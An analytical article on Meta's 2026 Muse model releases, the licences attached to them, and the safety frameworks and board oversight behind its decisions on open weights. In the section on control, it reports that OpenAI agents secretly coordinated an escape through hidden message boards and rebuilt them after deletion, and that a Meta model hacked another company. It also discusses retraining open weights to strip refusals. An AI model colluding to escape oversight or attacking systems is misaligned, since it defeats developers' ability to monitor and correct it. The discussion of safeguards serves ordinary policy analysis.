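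Several critics who shared Zuckerberg's dislike of concentration made this point. Ben Goertzel, a long-standing advocate of decentralised AI, wrote that people who depend on Meta's infrastructure and licences can use a system but have no power over it. He compared this to "home ownership in a company town", according to Shimabukuro (2026), who surveyed the reactions with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, agreed that a single centralised superintelligence would be dangerous. But he thought personal agents could create an "illusion of decentralization" while the same few owners kept control of the data centres, and he noted that an auction favours people with more money.

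Zuckerberg could reply with two safeguards from the essay. He promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, and he wanted agents to follow their user's values instead of the company's. A private mode would protect people's secrets but would not stop Meta from changing or withdrawing the agent. The second safeguard depends on Meta, which would still set what Zuckerberg called "important legal and safety boundaries".

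Open weights answer the objection better because Meta cannot withdraw them. People can also inspect a model they have downloaded, which mattered to Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that wanted people to be able to recognise when an AI is manipulating or cheating them. Anyone who takes the balance-of-power argument seriously should therefore want open weights as well as good products.

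Even open weights would not be enough, because the largest models need costly servers and few organisations can train a successor. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane, a lawyer at Fight for the Future, supported open models but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone ran systems Meta had designed, even fully open ones. He wanted as many competing developers as possible. In TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*, the writer Chris Tozzi distinguished access to AI from the freedom to develop it.

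### Control over the AI itself

Zuckerberg also meant this balance to protect people from AI. He imagined many agents with different goals checking one another as competitors do in an economy, and thought it would help if they came from several labs. Having several labs may be more important than he made it sound, because a billion copies of one model can share the same flaw and may cooperate when people expect them to compete. Platformer reported that before the attack on Hugging Face, agents at OpenAI had set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape, and that they rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them. The episode is a poor sign for Zuckerberg's idea but does not refute it, since those agents were not working for rival users.

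He also argued that if billions of people came to use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment" with their interests. Popularity is weak evidence of alignment. People can judge whether an agent books the right flight, but its behaviour in such tasks may not show what it would do with far more power.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence. Meta's model had recently hacked another company, one of at least three such incidents involving various developers' models, and he asked Chan and Ortutay what made Meta think it could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He called for governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development. Platformer reported that Meta's own vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, was among more than 1,100 AI company employees who signed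 a July statement asking the US government for a framework to slow development.

Zuckerberg's best answer to Aguirre is that a pause would have to bind Chinese labs too, or it would leave the strongest AI with whoever ignored it. He could also say that if nobody can control a superintelligence, keeping its weights private will not make it safe. Aguirre's objection is to building superintelligence, whether closed or open. But publishing the weights of a system that might misbehave adds a risk, because the developer can no longer shut down every copy.

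Zuckerberg came closest to Aguirre's fear when he discussed AI that improves itself. He wrote that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, or more, and become stronger than everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wanted people to direct "the significant majority" of the world's AI towards their own goals. If that means a majority of the computing power, it would be far too little by his own figure, because a system that was 100 times as efficient could run on 1% of the world's computing power and match the other 99%. A majority would protect people only if the improvements quickly spread to the other systems. Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, but a system pursuing its own goals might have good reason to keep its discoveries secret.

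## Which models did Meta open in 2026, and which did it keep?

Zuckerberg promised in his August essay that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models, and Meta published the first one, Muse Glimmer, the same day. It is small enough to run on a personal computer. Muse Spark Open followed in October and is 27 times larger. Meta also launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, that autumn, but did not release their weights.

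| Date in 2026 | Model | Purpose | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Agents that run on the user's own computer | Open weights, all commercial use allowed |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Coding, and multi-step tasks using other software | Closed, with a paid API |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Long, difficult tasks at work and at home | Closed |
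| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Coding and agents | Open weights, with limits on selling access |
| 9 November | Muse Ember | Cheap, repetitive tasks | Closed at launch, with a paid API |

### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and works with text and images. Hugging Face (2026) recommends it for coding, analysing documents and running a private personal assistant. Meta points out on its developer site that an agent that manages someone's schedule, replies and files needs deep access to their information. With Glimmer, none of that information has to leave the owner's machine. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* describes the model as far more interesting than Zuckerberg's essay and says it might appeal to companies for the same reason.

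Meta trained Glimmer mostly on the outputs of Muse Spark, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. It used logit distillation, in which the small model learns to match the probabilities the large one gives every possible next token. The small model learns more from each example this way than by copying only the token the large model produced. Meta then trained Glimmer on longer texts and on agent tasks, such as calling other software and recovering when a call fails.

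Uncompressed, the model needs more than 55 gigabytes of memory, far more than most consumer graphics cards have. Meta therefore compressed the weights to about four bits each, a quarter of the usual size, which brought the model under 20 gigabytes. Rounding the weights this way normally reduces accuracy slightly.

Glimmer did well in Meta's comparison with two open-weight models of about the same size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. Developers already had good models of this kind, so Glimmer's release gave little indication of what Meta would do with a model near the frontier.

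The licence was a bigger change. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the model if they keep the legal notices and mark the files they have changed. It omits the two terms of the Llama licence that the Open Source Initiative had objected to since 2023, a limit on the number of users and a list of forbidden uses. Artificial Analysis (2026) called it Meta's most permissive licence yet for an open model and gave Glimmer 44 on its Openness Index, which also covers what a developer discloses about training. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2, had the same score, and Llama 4 Maverick scored lower.

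Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, also welcomed the "true open source licence" (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). But she said the model is not fully open source, because Meta published the weights without the training data and code.

### Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder

Three weeks later Meta went back to closed releases. It offered Muse Spark 1.3 through its API and Muse Code, its programming tool. Mixpeek, which sells search software, tells its customers that the weights behind Meta's API model are closed.

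Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Spark 1.3 a score of 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At a higher setting available only to Meta's partners, it scored 62, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (66) and Claude Opus 5 (63). By this independent measure, the new lab had more or less reached the frontier fourteen months after the June 2025 memo, about when Zuckerberg had hoped. Meta launched a stronger model within six weeks.

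That model was Muse Wonder. Meta trained it and the more capable Muse Wonder Full at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the models' two main strengths as remembering what matters to a user from one conversation to the next and continuing to work at a difficult task when their first approach fails. Meta claimed the best results on several benchmarks for personal and professional agents, memory and coding. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* wrote that Meta had given no performance data for Wonder, but the launch post does compare both models with their rivals, using Meta's own figures.

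Developers could use Wonder through the API from the first day, while Wonder Full was available only to Muse Code subscribers. In the Muse app, Wonder was to reach paying subscribers first, and everyone else was to get specialised models developed with its help. Meta did not mention the weights in its launch announcement for the general public, although when it released the first Muse Spark in April, it had said it hoped to open later versions.

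Wang said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, though it wants to keep offering good open alternatives, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by TechCentral.ie. This was more direct than Zuckerberg's statement in July 2025, which said only that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened. Wang's "generally" allows for exceptions, but developers now knew not to expect Meta to release Wonder's weights.

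### Muse Spark Open

On 10 August Meta had promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It took a little over nine weeks. The open model, Muse Spark Open, differs slightly from the one Meta had been selling since 5 August. Meta gave it additional safety training so that it would resist misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming library.

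The guardrails are separate programs that a company can run alongside its model to check requests and answers. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have to run them, so safety depends more on the model's own training. Strictly speaking, then, Meta has not published the weights of the Muse Spark 1.2 that its customers used, though the difference is probably small for most purposes.

Spark Open accepts text, images and sound, and can take in a million tokens at once. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion, about 5%, are active for any one token. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) classifies it as a mixture-of-experts model, like Llama 4 Maverick. Many layers in such a model contain numerous separate blocks called experts, and a small program called a router selects a few of them for each token.

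A computer has to keep all 816 billion parameters in memory, because the router may select any expert for the next token. But it only has to read and calculate with the active parameters, so their number largely determines how fast the model runs.

At two bytes per weight, Spark Open would take up about 1,630 gigabytes. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on two Apple Mac Studios with M5 Ultra chips and 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together these hold 1,024 gigabytes, so the model fits only if each weight takes up at most slightly more than one byte.

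The chip can read 1.2 terabytes a second from its memory. At one byte per weight, reading the 42 billion active weights takes about 0.035 seconds, which limits the chip to roughly 29 tokens a second. The limit is higher if several machines share the reading. If the model used all its weights for every token, the limit would be about 1.5 tokens a second, too slow for almost any purpose.

*Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), an article on the Czech Apple site Letem světem Applem, reports that Apple measured just over 36 tokens a second on four of the machines. That is faster than most people read, but an agent working on a large program may write far more than its user reads, and 100,000 tokens would take about 45 minutes. Meta tested the model on such work, including fixing bugs in a real iPhone app and editing video, with everything running on the desktop machines.

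A small company could afford two Mac Studios with the maximum memory, but they are a serious purchase for a household. CNA noted that running open-weight models at scale can take considerable computing power and expertise. Most developers will probably rent Spark Open instead. Seven hosting companies, including Groq, Nebius and Together AI, offered it through their own APIs on the day of its release. Because the weights are open, developers who rent the model can move to another host or to their own machines and keep using it, whereas a Spark 1.3 customer who leaves Meta has to switch to a different model.

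### How far the open models are behind

Meta sold Muse Spark 1.2 for 71 days before it published a version of the weights. By then, Spark 1.3 had been out for six weeks and Wonder for three days. The delay was slightly longer than the two-month lead Zuckerberg had valued in his August essay. One release is not enough to establish a rule, and Meta has not said it will open Spark 1.3 or Wonder after a similar interval.

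The gap in ability is harder to measure. The best independent evidence is from September, when Artificial Analysis scored Spark 1.2 at 57 and Spark 1.3 at 61, or 62 at the setting for partners. This difference of four or five points is modest. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began using a newer model to grade some answers, which alone raised Spark 1.2's score by 2.7 points. Spark Open might also score slightly differently from Spark 1.2, since its additional safety training could change how it answers.

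Developers may be able to close part of this gap themselves. Spark Open and Spark 1.3 share the same base model, according to PyTorch, so Spark 1.3 is better mainly because of its post-training. A base model learns to predict text in the first and longest stage of training, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Artificial Analysis found that Spark 1.3's gains came mostly in science and in work as an agent. Meta supports Spark Open in TorchTitan, its software for training large models, so a company with enough hardware could continue the post-training on its own tasks. This would take considerably more computing power than running the model.

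Nobody outside Meta can catch up with Wonder in this way, because Wonder has a larger and stronger base model. To show what the base model contributes, Meta compared Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full on tasks it had concentrated on in post-training and tasks it had not. Wonder Full did better on the second group than its results on the first would predict, judging by how Spark 1.3's results on the two groups were related. Meta concluded that post-training carries over to new tasks better when the base model is stronger. The explanation is plausible, but Meta chose both groups of tasks and ran the tests itself.

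If the finding holds, the performance gap between Spark Open and Wonder could be larger in practice than on popular benchmarks, especially for people with unusual problems. Personal agents have to handle such problems all the time.

The models' latest scores on the Intelligence Index may not be comparable, because Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times since August. Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. In October Artificial Analysis was using version 4.3.2, which combined ten evaluations. Version 5.0 followed around the beginning of November. Artificial Analysis says its current version has nine evaluations and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. It includes new tests of coding and science, and harder subsets of two older tests.

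A score from September can therefore look much better than one from November for a model of the same ability. Artificial Analysis also publishes estimates for some models until it finishes its own tests, so a score may not be independent. Even two independent scores from the same version of the index would not fully measure how well Spark Open handles images or other languages, because the index consists mainly of English text.

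### Spark Open and its Chinese rivals

Meta calls Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States. It does not claim that the model is the best in the world, and the available evidence suggests that it is not. Eight days after the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked a new model from Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fourth among all open and closed models on its index. Artificial Analysis expected the model to lead the open-weight models, which suggests that Moonshot had announced the weights but not yet published them.

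In his August essay, Zuckerberg wanted American open models to beat the Chinese ones. In October, Meta could have tried to do this by opening Wonder, but it decided not to. The decision keeps Meta's best work from outsiders, but they may not be far behind the frontier if Moonshot publishes a model that ranks fourth in the world.

Meta may not hold its national lead for long either. Raschka's gallery of model designs already lists several more large models after Spark Open, including Inkling 2.

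Some developers will prefer Spark Open anyway. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has more than three times as many parameters, so it needs far more memory and would not fit on two Mac Studios. American companies worried about possible restrictions on Chinese models also now have a large domestic one. Wang told Bloomberg that he expected open source AI to dominate and wanted its centre of gravity to be in the United States, according to TechCentral.ie. He also expected developers in China to use Spark Open, and welcomed that.

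### The Muse Model License

Meta released Spark Open under its own Muse Model License rather than Glimmer's Apache licence. In the announcement, Meta said only that the licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free. Developers must accept conditions on Hugging Face before downloading the files there.

The main condition concerns companies that sell access to the model. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business that, together with its affiliates, had more than $20 million in gross revenue over the previous twelve months must notify Meta and sign a separate commercial agreement before offering the model, or "derivative outputs", through an API or a similar service. All the company's revenue counts, not just what it earns from the model. Researchers, independent developers and young start-ups can use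 Spark Open without paying. Developers may also fine-tune the model and distil smaller ones from it.

| | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Who needs a separate agreement with Meta | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Nobody | Companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue that sell access to the model |
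| Period that counts | The calendar month before the release | None | The previous twelve months |

The Llama limit affected only a few giant companies, but it barred them from every use of the model. The new limit affects more companies, but it restricts only offering the model to others. By Financial Express' account, a hospital group with $5 billion in revenue could run Spark Open for its own doctors without permission, while a hosting company with $30 million in revenue would need Meta's agreement to offer it to customers. The same hosting company could have offered Llama 4 freely.

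The limit also applies continuously, unlike Llama's. A start-up that begins renting out Spark Open with $15 million in revenue will need Meta's agreement once it passes $20 million, even though it is still using the same model.

Zuckerberg had wanted the Llama limit to make the largest cloud companies negotiate with Meta. The new limit covers much smaller companies, which are the most likely to compete with Meta's own API by offering nearly the same model at a lower price.

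What counts as selling access is less clear. A bank that uses Spark Open to answer customers' questions is selling banking services, but its answers could arguably count as "derivative outputs". Financial Express also says, more loosely, that the revenue limit applies to making money from the model at scale, which would cover far more companies than the condition it describes. A large company with a product built on the model would be wise to ask Meta first.

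The revenue limit conflicts with the Open Source Definition, as Llama's user limit did. Meta was more careful with its wording this time, calling Spark Open an "open-weight model" rather than open source in its main announcement, though the PyTorch team still described it as a "top open source choice for safety".

The distinction can also matter legally. TechCentral.ie notes that Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts truly open source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risks, and presents Meta's strategy as fitting this rule. Glimmer has a good claim to the exemption because of its Apache licence. Spark Open's claim looks doubtful because a company above the revenue limit cannot freely offer the model to others.

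Chinese developers don't all offer better terms. Financial Express contrasts Spark Open with DeepSeek's models, whose permissive licences let any cloud company host and resell them. But Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which Willison (2026) quoted in July, also requires a separate agreement before commercial use. He gave Moonshot credit for consistently calling the model "open weight". He also found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price, so open weights had not yet led to much price competition there.

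### Muse Ember, a small model that Meta sells

Meta's next model, Muse Ember, was small but came as a paid service. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* calls it the smallest of the Muse models, which would make it smaller than Glimmer. Meta designed Ember for simple, high-volume work, such as extracting data from documents, while a larger model does the planning. Meta charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and estimates that a task from the Intelligence Index costs $0.14 with Ember and $2.39 with Spark 1.3. Customers can also get Ember through Google's and Oracle's cloud services.

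Ember scored 36 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eight points more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. A week earlier, the French company Mistral's Large 4, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, had scored 26 on version 5.0 of the index, most likely the same version used for Ember. A model that cheap and capable would have been very popular as a download.

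Meta evidently does not open a model just because it is small. It trained Glimmer on the outputs of Muse Spark, but it trained Ember with the help of Wonder Full, its best model. Both of the Muse models Meta has opened come from the Spark generation, and it launched every model it has made with Wonder as closed. If Meta published Ember's weights, it would give away some of what Ember learned from Wonder Full.

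## How does Meta decide whether weights are safe to release?

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which included rules on what it could open. Five months later, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, and by October it was testing models under rules with a third name. All of these rules concern catastrophes, such as a biological attack. Meta handles lesser harms, such as bad advice or breaches of privacy, through other procedures.

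### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Meta (2025) began with six outcomes it wanted to prevent, three involving cyberattacks or large-scale fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how somebody might cause it with an AI's help. In one scenario, a small group with little skill learns enough to carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, an AI carries out every step of a break-in to a company's fully patched network, for much less than criminals would charge.

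Meta then sorted models into three risk levels according to how much they would help bring about a scenario. A model was critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without it, and Meta could not reduce the danger. Meta would stop developing such a model and limit access to a few experts. A model was high risk if it would help significantly without making any scenario possible. Meta would not release a high-risk model outside the company, either through an API or as a download, and would try to reduce the risk to moderate. It could release a moderate-risk model.

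An unnamed "leadership team" made the final decision. Meta set no numerical limits because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support them, so outsiders could not have predicted how it would rate a particular model.

Meta also compared what people could do with a model to what they could already do with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If a rival had already published a model with dangerous knowledge, an equally knowledgeable model from Meta would add little danger, so Meta could release it. This makes sense for any single release, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download a similar one. But if several developers reason this way, each can publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last without exceeding its own risk limit.

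The rules also covered only the most advanced models. In the introduction, Meta applied the rules to models that match or exceed the best available, but its formal definition included only models that exceed the best. A strong model several months behind the leaders, like those whose weights Meta has since released, could therefore have fallen outside the rules.

In the same document, Meta wrote that it intended to "continue to openly release models to the ecosystem" as long as they passed its process. Less than six months later, Zuckerberg published his warning about being careful.

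### What Meta changed in April 2026

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta called it "significantly updated and more rigorous" in a post the next day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta kept the three levels but changed what they mean.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Continue only with safeguards that make the risk acceptable. |
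| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |

The change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" makes less difference in practice than the wording suggests. Meta already planned in 2025 to lower the risk of a model rated high to moderate. In the new version, the level describes the model before Meta adds any safeguards, so a high rating indicates how much work Meta has to do before a launch. The critical level works in much the same way. However, outsiders lost a plain instruction to stop, which they could have held Meta to more easily than a judgement that its safeguards were sufficient.

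Several other changes made the rules stricter. A model now "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, which is a much easier condition to meet than being the one thing the attack needs to succeed. In the main hacking scenario, the target is now a network with security typical of its kind, rather than the best available. A model that could break into an ordinary hospital but not a well-defended bank might have passed in 2025 and failed in 2026. The rules now also cover loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI.

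The new definition of a frontier model also covers more models. A model counts if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models, or at least as capable as one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. It also counts if Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so training it on, say, 40 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, though later stages of training would add to this. For open models of this design, the test of dangerous abilities may therefore matter more than the amount of computation.

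In the later version of its Framework, Meta no longer says that it intends to continue releasing models openly. It still lists the benefits of sharing weights, but only for sharing "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework". Neither version obliges Meta to openly release a model that passes the Framework's assessment, and Meta says its final decisions may consider factors other than catastrophic risk.

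### Who makes the decision

Meta now says that its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and a director of alignment and risk assign each model its level. Either can request more tests or safeguards, or approve the model for deployment, though Meta says elsewhere that deployment requires the chief AI officer's approval.

This makes it clearer who is to blame for a bad decision, but Wang also runs the organisation that builds the models and wants to launch them. He supervises the director, whose job includes carrying out the risk assessments. Employees who think Meta has broken its own rules can report this confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate. But their reports, including any about Wang's own approvals, go to Wang and the director as well as to a separate internal governance team.

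### Does an open model face a stricter test?

For every kind of release, the risk remaining after safeguards must be moderate or lower. But under the April 2026 rules, Meta tests a model against more capable attackers if it might release the weights, so the same model could be approved for use through an API but not for download.

Testers of a closed model consider attackers who can only send it requests and try to trick it into answering. If the weights are open, or an API lets customers fine-tune the model, testers also consider attackers who train it further. They have to do some of that training themselves in the dangerous field to estimate how capable an attacker could make the model.

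The clearest example is cybersecurity. Testers first give a model simple hacking puzzles, each with one target and few defences. If it scores at least 75% in any category when allowed ten attempts per puzzle, they move on to more realistic attacks. This threshold is lower than it sounds, because a model that solves a puzzle on 13% of single attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87^10). Meta rates any model that reaches the threshold as high risk, and does not deploy it, until the harder tests are finished.

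In the harder tests, a model earns a high rating if it completes even one realistic attack on a network of many machines without setting off the standard alarms, or if it can exploit a critical flaw in popular software. Testers examine the basic model for internal use, add helpful tools for an API, and add both tools and fine-tuning for open weights. The stricter procedure for open models is sensible because it tries to measure the model an attacker would have.

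The rules for biological safeguards are less reassuring. Meta's example of an acceptable result for a model above the moderate level is refusing or answering safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for making biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use known tricks to get around the refusals. Meta also wants other strong evidence, and says it may set a higher bar for more dangerous models or riskier kinds of release. But it does not say how often a model must still refuse after someone has retrained it.

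If Meta rates a model high, it must also protect the weights against theft, which would achieve nothing if it then published them. Together, the rules seem to imply that Meta should open only models it rates moderate or lower before safeguards. But Meta never says this, and its definition of deployment includes open release, so it could argue that good safeguards make even a model rated high safe to open.

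### Why safeguards may not survive a download

When people use a model on Meta's servers, several safeguards can prevent it from giving an attacker a dangerous answer. The model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs check requests and replies. Meta can also limit how often someone asks, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. If somebody discovers a way around these safeguards, Meta can add more.

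The model's own training is the only safeguard that goes with the weights, and someone who downloads them can train the model further to undo its refusals, as Zuckerberg conceded in 2024. Altering a very large model takes expensive hardware and some expertise, and Meta may consider this when it assesses the risk. But only one person has to succeed, because that person can share the altered copy with everyone else.

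Meta tests a model before launch with the tools available at the time. If better tools later make the model more dangerous, Meta can restrict or withdraw it only if the company has kept the weights private.

Meta considers what the model can do without its refusals. Testers can fine-tune a version that refuses nothing and measure its abilities. If even this version could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe, it matters much less whether the refusals last. But the result depends on how much effort the testers make. A determined group with specialist knowledge might get more out of the model than Meta's staff did, and an open release gives them as much time as they want.

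Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Zuckerberg suggested in 2024, might give more lasting protection. Someone who downloaded the model would then have to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove the refusals. But the same knowledge can be useful for medicine, and an agent could look some of it up. For chemical and biological risks, Meta describes safeguards such as safety training and systems that block dangerous replies, but it doesn't mention filtering the training data.

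Keeping weights private is less useful against the third kind of risk, loss of control, which Meta thinks may be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use only by its own staff. But one of Meta's two main concerns about loss of control is losing the ability to monitor an AI while it works. Meta can't monitor a downloaded model, so it has to rely on the people running the model to do so.

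### Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

Muse Spark was the first model Meta launched after changing its rules. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for the model's use within the Meta AI assistant. According to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026), Meta said the model refused dangerous biological and chemical requests and lacked the autonomy or hazardous tendencies needed to cause a disaster.

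The assessment covered the assistant with Meta's safeguards in place, so it could not show that the weights were safe to publish. The assessment is also consistent with Wang's later explanation that Meta kept Muse Spark closed after warnings of biological and other risks during training, because under Meta's rules a model that is dangerous without safeguards can be acceptable with them.

Meta tested the model again as it added abilities and users. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that running several copies of the model together did not change its risk levels. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* reassessed all three kinds of risk for that version, which outside developers could connect to their own software. The process should work this way, since a model that can operate other software may be more dangerous than one that can only talk.

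When Meta launched Muse Wonder, its strongest series, in October, it published a model card describing the models' abilities, tests and risks. The card reportedly flags chemical and biological risk before safeguards are applied. If that amounts to a high rating, the April rules would still have let Meta sell access to Wonder, as long as its safeguards reduced the risk. Opening the weights would have been much harder to justify, because the safeguards would have had to withstand retraining. Meta would then have had a real reason under the rules to keep Wonder closed, whatever other reasons it had.

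### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

The question is easier for small models. The card reproduced in *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates Glimmer, the first open Muse model, as moderate or lower for chemical and biological risk. Meta's rules require no special safeguards against catastrophe at this level, so by that standard it would not matter if somebody removed Glimmer's refusals. They could still use the model for ordinary scams or spam, which these ratings are not meant to cover.

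Muse Spark Open is the hardest test yet of Meta's caution because it is by far the most capable model the company has released openly. Meta says that after the extra safety training, the model showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and met the thresholds for release.

Those thresholds come from the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which Meta discusses on its page "Developing capable models responsibly". Meta may have changed its levels or pass marks since April, so the earlier figures are only a rough guide to what Spark Open had to meet. In the announcement, Meta gives no figures and says only that the framework covers the most severe risks. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and said on release day that a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

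It would be especially useful to know how dangerous Spark Open was before its safety training, and what happened when testers tried to undo that training. If Meta rated the untrained model's risk as high, the decision to publish depends almost entirely on the training, whereas if the rating was moderate or lower, the training was an additional precaution and the decision does not depend on whether it lasts. A high refusal rate in an unaltered model would not show whether the training can be undone, and the people Meta has most reason to worry about would alter the model.

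It also matters whether Meta publishes the report before the weights. In April Meta promised a report "in a timely manner" for each frontier release, and a prompt update when a closed model becomes open. A full report soon after launch would arguably keep this promise. For a closed model, the delay would do little harm because Meta could still respond if a reader found a mistake. Meta gave up that option for Spark Open when it published the weights.

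### How critics and defenders weigh the risk

Critics doubt that a company should design and grade its own safety tests, particularly when it cannot undo a release. Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory tests, could benefit if they burdened open models more than the closed ones Anthropic sells, but the objection does not depend on his motives. Meta chooses the scenarios, the tests and the pass marks, and it can change any of them shortly before a launch, as it did in April. Meta may have spent months preparing the new rules and the new model together, which would be a good reason for the timing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

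Defenders of open weights reply that secrecy is also dangerous. New America's *Responsible Use* quotes an open letter whose signatories called the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Independent researchers can repeat the developer's tests on an open model, which would be a good way to check Meta's claims about Spark Open. But they can start only once the weights are released, and attackers get access at the same time.

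Meta (2024) argued in a submission to the US government that openness need not be reckless. It said that it was "not dogmatic" about open source, that its licence banned harmful uses, and that it had sometimes withheld tools because the risks were too high. It also published safety tools such as Llama Guard, which checks what goes into and comes out of a model. These tools help developers who want their products to behave well, but they don't stop someone who ignores the licence and leaves Llama Guard out.

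The defenders' best argument is probably that a release adds little when attackers can already download Kimi K3 and other open models. In April, Meta partly accepted a stricter comparison. When it decides which catastrophes its rules should cover, it now asks what people could do without any general-purpose AI. But in experiments that measure how much a model helps, the comparison group may still use existing AI models.

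Both comparisons are useful. Comparing a model with existing ones shows what Meta's release would change, while comparing it with having no AI at all shows how much danger the industry as a whole has created. Meta would be more convincing if it published both comparisons for each open model. Readers could then see whether a model passed because it was safe or because others were already just as dangerous.

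### The board's power to approve the rules

In his August 2026 essay on Meta's website, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was setting up a system in which its independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Under the April rules, the board had only a general duty to oversee the company's compliance.

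This is an improvement on paper, because Wang could no longer change the criteria without approval from outside his organisation. But Zuckerberg did not say whether the board would review a model before or after its release, whether it could block a release, or whether anyone outside Meta would see its conclusions. A review after release would come too late to prevent harm from open weights.

The directors would also depend on Meta's staff for most of their information. Few company directors can judge whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Meta's directors could hire outside specialists to repeat the most important tests, but Zuckerberg did not mention this.

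Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is a "founder-controlled company". He holds most of the shareholder votes, and shareholders elect the directors. Under American company law and stock-exchange rules, an independent director is broadly someone who does not work for the company and has no close business tie to it that would affect their judgement. Meta's directors can meet that standard even though Zuckerberg's votes decide whether they are elected. If they refused to approve a release he wanted, he could replace them at the next election.

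The board still provides some check. Directors have legal duties to the company, and some care about their reputations. If several resigned over a dangerous model, the public would notice, and Zuckerberg would have to explain himself to investors and regulators. He would find it harder to overrule a board than to ignore a subordinate's advice. But the arrangement relies on his willingness to accept a refusal. He argued that the heads of the other leading labs also have extensive authority over releases, which is a fair point about the industry but doesn't make Meta's board more independent.

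Muse Spark Open was an early opportunity for Meta to show the new system in use, but its release announcement did not mention the board. The directors may have approved the criteria and reviewed the model in private, but Meta could easily have said so and given the date of their review.

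## Was Meta's caution about safety, competition or money?

In the July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg gave safety as his only reason for being careful about open source. A few hours later, on Meta's earnings call, the first reason he gave investors was about competitors.

### Zuckerberg's answer on the earnings call

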